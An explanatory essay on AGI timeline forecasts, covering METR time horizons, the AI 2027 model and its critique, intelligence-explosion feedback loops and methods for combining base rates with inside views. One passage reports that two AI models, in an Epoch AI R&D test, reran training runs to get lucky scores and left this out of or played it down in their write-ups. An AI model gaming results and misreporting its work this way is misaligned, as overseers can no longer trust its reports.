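Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the task length at which *p* is 50% (the 50% time horizon), and *β* measures how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, *β* is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 64% on a one-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task.

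These percentages mostly describe differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works unattended. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

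Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months. In January 2026 METR replaced some of the tasks and added others, bringing the total to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times for the old and new sets:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
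| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Recent progress is faster with either set of tasks. But changing the tasks was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because the estimates for old models fell while those for newer ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figures for 2019 are the same partly because METR reused the oldest models' earlier scores instead of retesting them.

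Measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most to a forecast. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem when they reanalysed the results of 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, but tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons grew from about four minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about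 an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and some of that fast growth may have come from the small difference in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. This small difference can't explain the growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs are less tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. They found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but was improving about as fast on them as on the less messy ones.

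The people METR timed also had no experience with the projects. When Kwa and colleagues took real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI's success rate matched the rate predicted from the contractors' times and was lower than the rate predicted from the maintainers' times. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes work that takes a newcomer two hours but might take an experienced employee less than half an hour.

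METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### From a trend to a date

The calculation for turning a time horizon into a date is simple:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

METR's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours at a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, counts a working year as 2,000. Starting from the 12 hours gives these dates:

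| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| One year of work | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brings the one-month target forward by 11 months and the one-year target forward by 22. Setting the target at a year of work instead of a month delays the date by 25 months with the seven-month doubling time and by 14 with the four-month one. The four resulting dates span three years, even though they share the same starting point.

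Requiring an 80% success rate adds about 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster. The starting point is also uncertain, as METR's range for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's measured horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

In 2025, METR projected that AI would reach a one-month time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon has kept doubling every 89 days, the rate since 2024, AI will reach one month in January 2027, and METR could not reliably detect this with its current tasks.

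To get from these dates to a forecast of AGI, a forecaster has to decide which time horizon on tidy software tasks corresponds to AI that can take over real research or most other work.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, made that decision explicitly for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. Its timelines model forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply than the researcher. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

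The modellers gave about 40% of the probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a *superexponential* curve, meaning one that grows faster than an exponential. In their version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so that the first took 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The physicist titotal showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) that the total time for *n* doublings never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, even if it starts from a horizon of one nanosecond.

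| 80% time horizon | Months from the start, constant doubling time | Months from the start, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 42 | 28 |
| One year of work | 58 | 34 |
| Ten years of work | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 |

The horizon required for a superhuman coder affects the forecast much less if the curve is superexponential. Lifland thought the required horizon was ten years, while one of his co-authors thought six weeks was enough. Their dates are more than two years apart with a constant doubling time, but only about eight months apart with the superexponential curve.

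titotal found little support for that curve. One of the modellers' arguments was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But if older models had waited longer for release, true progress was slower than the release dates suggest, so the argument pointed the other way. Another was that going from tasks of a week to tasks of a year may take fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

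He also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Other defensible curves for the same data have the superhuman coder arriving anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

Even the "exponential" option accelerated, because the modellers added a separate speed-up for AI's help with research. When titotal ran that part backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the modellers had estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 3–30%. In the code for the second method, which the modellers preferred, the forecasters had entered their own dates, although the method appeared to depend on a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench test. A graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model.

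Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, dropped the argument about release delays, and agreed that the graph did not represent the model. They defended using judgment where there was no data, and called their model the least bad available. Lifland thought the case for acceleration was strongest at long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He accepted that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was much less likely without built-in acceleration, though he still put the chance above 10%. A revised model he had already written gave medians of 2029 and 2030.

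Lifland's argument about long horizons is plausible. An AI that could do anything a person can do in a century would probably not find a thousand years of work much harder. This supports acceleration at some point, but it does not establish the 10% figure or show that the acceleration had begun by 2025.

Later results allow a rough test. An 80% horizon that started at 15 minutes would reach one hour after fourteen months if it doubled every seven months, 2.2 hours if it doubled every 4.5 months, and 2.9 hours on the superexponential curve, ignoring the separate research speed-up. METR's figure for Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. The modellers were right to expect faster progress than the long-run trend. But a constant doubling time of a little under four months would also produce 3.1 hours, so the result does not show that growth was accelerating. The two curves differ clearly only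 at longer horizons, where METR's measurements are no longer reliable.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The forecasters' expectations had moved later during 2025, and they moved earlier in 2026:

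| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. Based on these measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of what the measurements mean. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision.

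By August, the forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons as the main input. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added an alternative that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and another, which they prefer, that uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

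In the simple version of the model, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time can shrink as automation approaches.

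The current uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic staff who answered an internal survey in April 2026 put it at 4 on average, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date in September 2027, 1.2 gives May 2029, and 1.04 gives the spring of 2030.

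Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which he considered some reason for more confidence. But he chose the inputs for all of them, including the level of uplift, revenue or time horizon at which an automated coder arrives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen the inputs.

The ranges in the August forecasts differ even more than the medians. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates were June 2027 and October 2070, and Halstead's were January 2027 and January 2050. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, when the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030. He now thinks his own date was better.

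The three forecasters also clarified in August that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they had not settled before. A government slowdown would therefore not make the forecasts wrong, but a forecast of the actual date has to allow for such delays.

### Scoring the scenario's speed

The project can also update its dates by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario and estimating how fast they are unfolding relative to it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, puts the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace.

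The measured pace depends on which predictions the graders include and how they combine them. In the first grading, averaging by category gave 58–66%, but averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In August they removed some older predictions and changed how they scored the effect of AI on research, so not all of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress.

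Some of the scenario's story has been less accurate than its numerical predictions. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. The largest numerical error was about how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. Still, 70–90% is a good result for a scenario that many people considered absurdly fast, and it is better evidence than the model's output because the predictions were public before the events. It is weaker evidence about the future, since the scenario's most dramatic changes come after the automated coder.

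### What repeated revision shows

A sound forecast should not move in a predictable direction. If a forecaster expects next month's evidence to bring her date forward, she already has a reason to bring it forward today. Her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028, and that the next models are equally likely to be impressive or disappointing. If impressive models would raise her probability to 55%, disappointing ones must lower it to 25%.

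However, a forecaster's median date can move later even if she has made no mistake. If she gives AGI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, her median is always about 6.6 years away, so her median date moves a year later each year that AGI does not arrive.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, and in April and August 2026 they moved them earlier. If revisions in either direction are equally likely, two in a row will go the same way half the time, so this record does not show bias. Redwood Research also changed direction: its forecast moved later in 2025, but its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) replaces an earlier expectation that progress would slow in 2026 with one that it will speed up.

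The size of the revisions is a greater concern. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by late 2029. Eight months later he gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Strong evidence had appeared in between, but a planner who used either forecast should expect the next one to differ by a year or more.

Models with many adjustable inputs can also reflect their authors' expectations, because modellers naturally recheck inputs more carefully when a result seems implausible than when it seems right. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. But a model can also change a forecaster's mind. In 2025,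 Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 largely because of the project's own model.

Inputs that outsiders can measure protect best against this bias, and METR's time horizon was the most useful of these. It has no reliable readings above 16 hours, so forecasters have to rely more on revenue and on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Companies can count revenue precisely, but it also depends on prices and demand.

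## Would AI progress speed up sharply once AI does the research?

An AI that can replace AI researchers would be doing the work that produces better AI, so each improvement could help it find the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process, now called *recursive self-improvement*, in 1965. He wrote that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion need not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

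### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, in a series of blog posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Yudkowsky took the inside view. Evolution produced the human brain, and people used their brains to build science and industry, but they could not use science to redesign the brain. He argued that an AI could work on its own design, so any gain in ability would also make it better at improving itself. He thought a single project might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours.

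Hanson took the outside view, with past changes in economic growth as his reference class. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it more than 60 times faster again. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

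That is a bold forecast, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought none would, because he expected many people and firms to improve different technologies and build on each other's work, as they had in earlier revolutions. He also objected that economists had checked their ideas about growth against data, while nobody had checked Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement. Yudkowsky objected that this data came from a world in which the design of the human brain never changed.

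Both objections are good, because two changes in growth are a very small reference class and a mechanism that has never operated has no record. So far, several companies have released models of similar ability within months of each other, which looks more like Hanson's picture. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI does the research, and people still set the priorities and judge the results, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026.

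### Continuous change can be fast

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered a third position in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AI would already transform the economy and give its owners great military power. By the time anyone built a vastly superhuman system, the world around it would be changing almost as fast.

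Christiano called this a "slow takeoff" and defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. AI would have large effects earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, where little happens until the final jump. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

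His argument depends on a slightly worse version having slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the first nuclear reactor. Its builders added uranium and graphite one layer at a time, and each layer changed the reaction only a little. But once the reactor passed a certain size, the reaction kept growing instead of dying out.

Progress can therefore be continuous, with no jump from one model to the next, and still be alarmingly fast. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model of AGI dates used the record of research since 1956, later modelled takeoff. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

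### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers, also looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty measures of past technology. It found ten jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. On average, a measure had a large jump about once in a thousand years, which implies roughly a 1% chance in any given decade. The true rate for a typical technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of the measures after someone suggested they contained a jump.

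This base rate is evidence against a takeoff that consists of one sudden leap. It is much weaker evidence against a steep but continuous rise, which would not have counted as a jump. The result also depends on the measure used. The first nuclear weapons were an enormous leap in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in energy per dollar. A new AI might likewise jump ahead in ability but cost so much to run that its economic effects grew smoothly.

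### Two readings of economic history

Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. Judging by this record, AI might keep growth at about 2% rather than raise it.

Growth looks very different over a longer period. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that, over about a million years of history, growth had sped up roughly in proportion to the number of people alive, as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A simple feedback loop can explain this. More people have more ideas, and better ideas let the land feed more people.

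The loop weakened in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children, so new ideas no longer produced more people to have ideas. This reconciles the two readings. If AI can do research, money can again buy more researchers, by buying chips to run them on, and growth could return to its older, accelerating pattern. If AI only helps human researchers, their number still limits growth. Economic history alone can't settle which reading applies, because that depends on what AI can do.

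### The mathematics of the feedback loop

The usual model of the loop concerns *software efficiency*, the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. The key quantity is *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. (It has nothing to do with the correlation or the interest rate that share the letter.) Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. The model then works as follows:

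1. To double efficiency once, the total research done so far must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
3. But each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month.
4. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, which equals 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

Each doubling is quicker than the last when *r* is above 1 and slower when *r* is below 1. Yudkowsky's reactor has the same kind of threshold. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

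| *r* | Change in the time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | None | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Progress can speed up even while ideas become harder to find. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it finishes sooner. Most industries need ever more researchers to keep progress steady, but this does not show that *r* is below 1, because a human workforce does not grow when it makes a discovery.

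With *r* at 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after about 55 months, for the same reason that the time horizon did in the *AI 2027* timelines model. Ord doubts that anyone expects this to happen literally, and he points out that the equations leave out the minimum time each round of the loop takes. If training and testing each new system takes at least a month, growth can be faster than exponential for a long time, but it can't reach infinity on a fixed date, because that would require the time per round to shrink towards zero.

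Progress can also be very fast when *r* is below 1. Suppose efficiency doubles every six months while people do the research, and automation then multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling would take about 18 days. With *r* at 0.8, each later doubling would take longer than the last, but doublings would slow to six months again only after about two and a half years, when efficiency had risen about 10,000-fold. A larger increase in research effort would produce a larger initial burst, though *r* would still determine whether progress kept accelerating.

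### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability falls above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below it. They put little weight on these estimates because the available measures of both research effort and progress are poor.

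A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows why the answer is so uncertain. If progress has been steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. By one estimate, efficiency has tripled every year. The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples too. That makes *r* equal to 1, which is the threshold.

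Other published estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year, for the main phase of training large models, to tenfold for the whole process. If effort still triples each year, the first gives an *r* of 0.8 and the second 2.1. The estimates cover different things and different years, so neither *r* is very reliable. But they show that disagreement about past data alone can change a forecast from slowing progress to explosive progress.

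### Is the loop already strong enough?

The simple model starts when AI does all the research. To find out whether progress could sustain its own acceleration before then, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research today. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past data, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. Acceleration sustains itself if:

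*r* × (proportional rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

If *r* is 1, each point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score on the index rose by 16 points. AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero at the start of that period, and Anthropic's internal survey put it at fourfold in 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, partly because labour is only one input to research.

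The technologist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026) is more sceptical, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% figure implies that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from how much one believes the engineers. With the other inputs unchanged, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to a 1.3- to 1.6-fold total gain in research productivity since early 2025. That is close to the 1.4- to 2-fold gain that technical workers reported in a METR survey, so Naam's figure is not extreme.

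Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each further gain takes exponentially more money and computing, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. The last claim is the most doubtful. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who are also sceptical of an explosion, find that progress has accelerated, though each unit of progress costs more than the last. METR, using Anthropic's internal data, also attributed most of a recent acceleration at the company to AI. Naam warns that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

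An average of 9% can also hide a recent rise. If AI's benefit to researchers went from twofold to fourfold over only the last four points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold would also fall to about 7% if *r* were 2.1. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average over the past two years, but poor evidence about the next two. Two of the paper's authors draw a similar conclusion in a July note (METR, 2026). They list many reasons why an acceleration might fade, find none overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

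Forecasters have rarely estimated the chance of a sharp speed-up. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

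How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when one input can easily take the place of another. Suppose that labour makes up a third of research costs and that AI makes labour a thousand times more plentiful, while the computing available for experiments stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
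|---|---|
| 2 | About 126-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour and computing replace each other easily in one version of their model but hardly at all in the version that allows for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, so the evidence supports both the top and the bottom of the table.

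The limit also changes the threshold for *r*. At an elasticity of 1, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 26%, and each doubling of efficiency would be quicker than the last only if *r* were above 3. Better software eases the limit by letting the same chips run more experiments. That helps less if researchers have to test an idea on the largest models before they can trust it.

Some of the best ideas may work only at large scale. Research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once the supply of chips stops growing. But companies may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger models. If chips became scarce, companies would have more reason to look for methods that use fewer of them.

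The supply of chips will not stay fixed, since better AI earns money that pays for more of them. This second loop is slower because it requires factories, power stations and planning permission. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

### Research that is hard to check

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automation to come suddenly. He argues, in Smith's summary, that AI became extremely good at mathematics within a few years because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research also produces scores that a computer can check, so he expects AI to improve at it just as suddenly. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people.

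An experiment at Anthropic supports him. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best AI methods beat the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

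In a harder test, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that method or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

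Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

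GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the work was under way and had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original result, so the obstacles include making a known idea work as well as coming up with one.

Owen and Bye's test covers a single, demanding invention. Published methods are the successes among many human attempts, and the test did not give a human team the same budget to see how often it would succeed. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment only had to beat a day's work. Both tasks had numerical scores, so checkability alone can't explain why AI did well on one and badly on the other. The cost and reliability of the check probably matter too. A computer can verify a proof cheaply and with certainty, whereas a training run is expensive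 and its score varies by chance, a weakness that Sol and Fable 5 exploited. Patel's comparison with mathematics is therefore weakest for the large experiments that new training methods depend on.

AI may also make fast progress on the easy parts of research and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples but picks only the low-hanging ones. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's cost to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down unless AI learned to improve the other process as well.

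The gains might also stay within AI research and similar fields. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs require. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities, so AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work where success is hard to measure. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. This imbalance might not last, because an AI searching for better algorithms could find one that learns new jobs from a few examples.

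## How can the two views be combined when new evidence arrives?

Most people who forecast AI have some sympathy with both views. They know that long-run growth rates have rarely changed, but they can see how AI that does research might change them. On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence that AI was already greatly speeding up one company's research, and within days several forecasters had moved their predicted dates much earlier. Whether they moved them too far depends on how they should have combined the new evidence with what they already believed.

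### Adjusting a base rate

The simplest method is to start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky's formula does this for quantities such as book sales. For a yes-or-no question, the usual tool is *Bayes' rule*:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if yes ÷ chance of the evidence if no)

A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The starting odds are the base rate expressed as odds. The fraction in brackets, called the *likelihood ratio*, comes from the inside view, because judging how likely some evidence is under each answer requires knowledge of the case.

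*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) discusses the American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. About 13% of all countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East 3 of 18 countries (17%) did. The intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had weapons programmes, but never discussed a base rate in their assessments. To get from 17% to 95%, an analyst needs evidence that is about 95 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not. An analyst who had done this calculation would probably have asked whether the evidence was that strong. The required ratio depends on the reference class. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and an analyst who started from 50% for that reason would have needed a ratio of only 19.

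When a question has no usable reference class, people can still use Bayesian methods to express their beliefs, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The starting odds are then a judgment, and careful people can disagree about them.

### Combining several models

Luke Muehlhauser, in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), recommends using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and only then adjusting the result with an inside view. In his example, a diner choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city combines rough predictions from online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own usual taste in food. But if she has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, she should overrule the combined prediction, because none of the predictions in it accounts for the fruit's effect.

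Muehlhauser thinks an outside view works best when past cases share their causes with the new one, and an inside view works best when people understand the causes well and few past cases share them. He cites processor speeds, which had risen for decades. A simple outside view implied that they would keep rising, but the physics of heat suggested a limit around 2005, and they stopped rising in 2004.

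One commenter suspected hindsight. Another then read the chip industry's official roadmaps and found that they had warned of a possible wall between 2003 and 2005, which was quite accurate. But the second commenter found nobody who had predicted that progress *would* stop, and the tables in the roadmaps kept listing speeds that proved far too high. The roadmaps described those speeds as targets, which may excuse the error. Even so, the industry had identified the obstacle years ahead and did not lower its figures to account for it.

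Weights matter most when the views are far apart. Suppose a forecaster's outside view gives AGI a 10% chance by 2036 and her inside view gives it 60%. With equal weights she gets 35%, and with four-fifths of the weight on the outside view she gets 20%. She should average the probabilities rather than the dates. If the median is 2029 in one view and 2100 in the other, the halfway date is about 2064, which neither view supports.

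The same arithmetic works for combining different people's forecasts. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting tournaments* that the project beat the crowd's simple average partly by tuning how it combined forecasts. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock described algorithms that draw on forecasters' track records. Nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI, so the weights for AGI forecasts have to come from judgment or from track records on questions about the much nearer future.

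### What training in comparison classes achieved

The project also tested whether people can learn to reason this way. Its organisers randomly assigned volunteers to a training group or a control group and gave them 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The training took less than an hour and began with comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes. It also taught people to average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.

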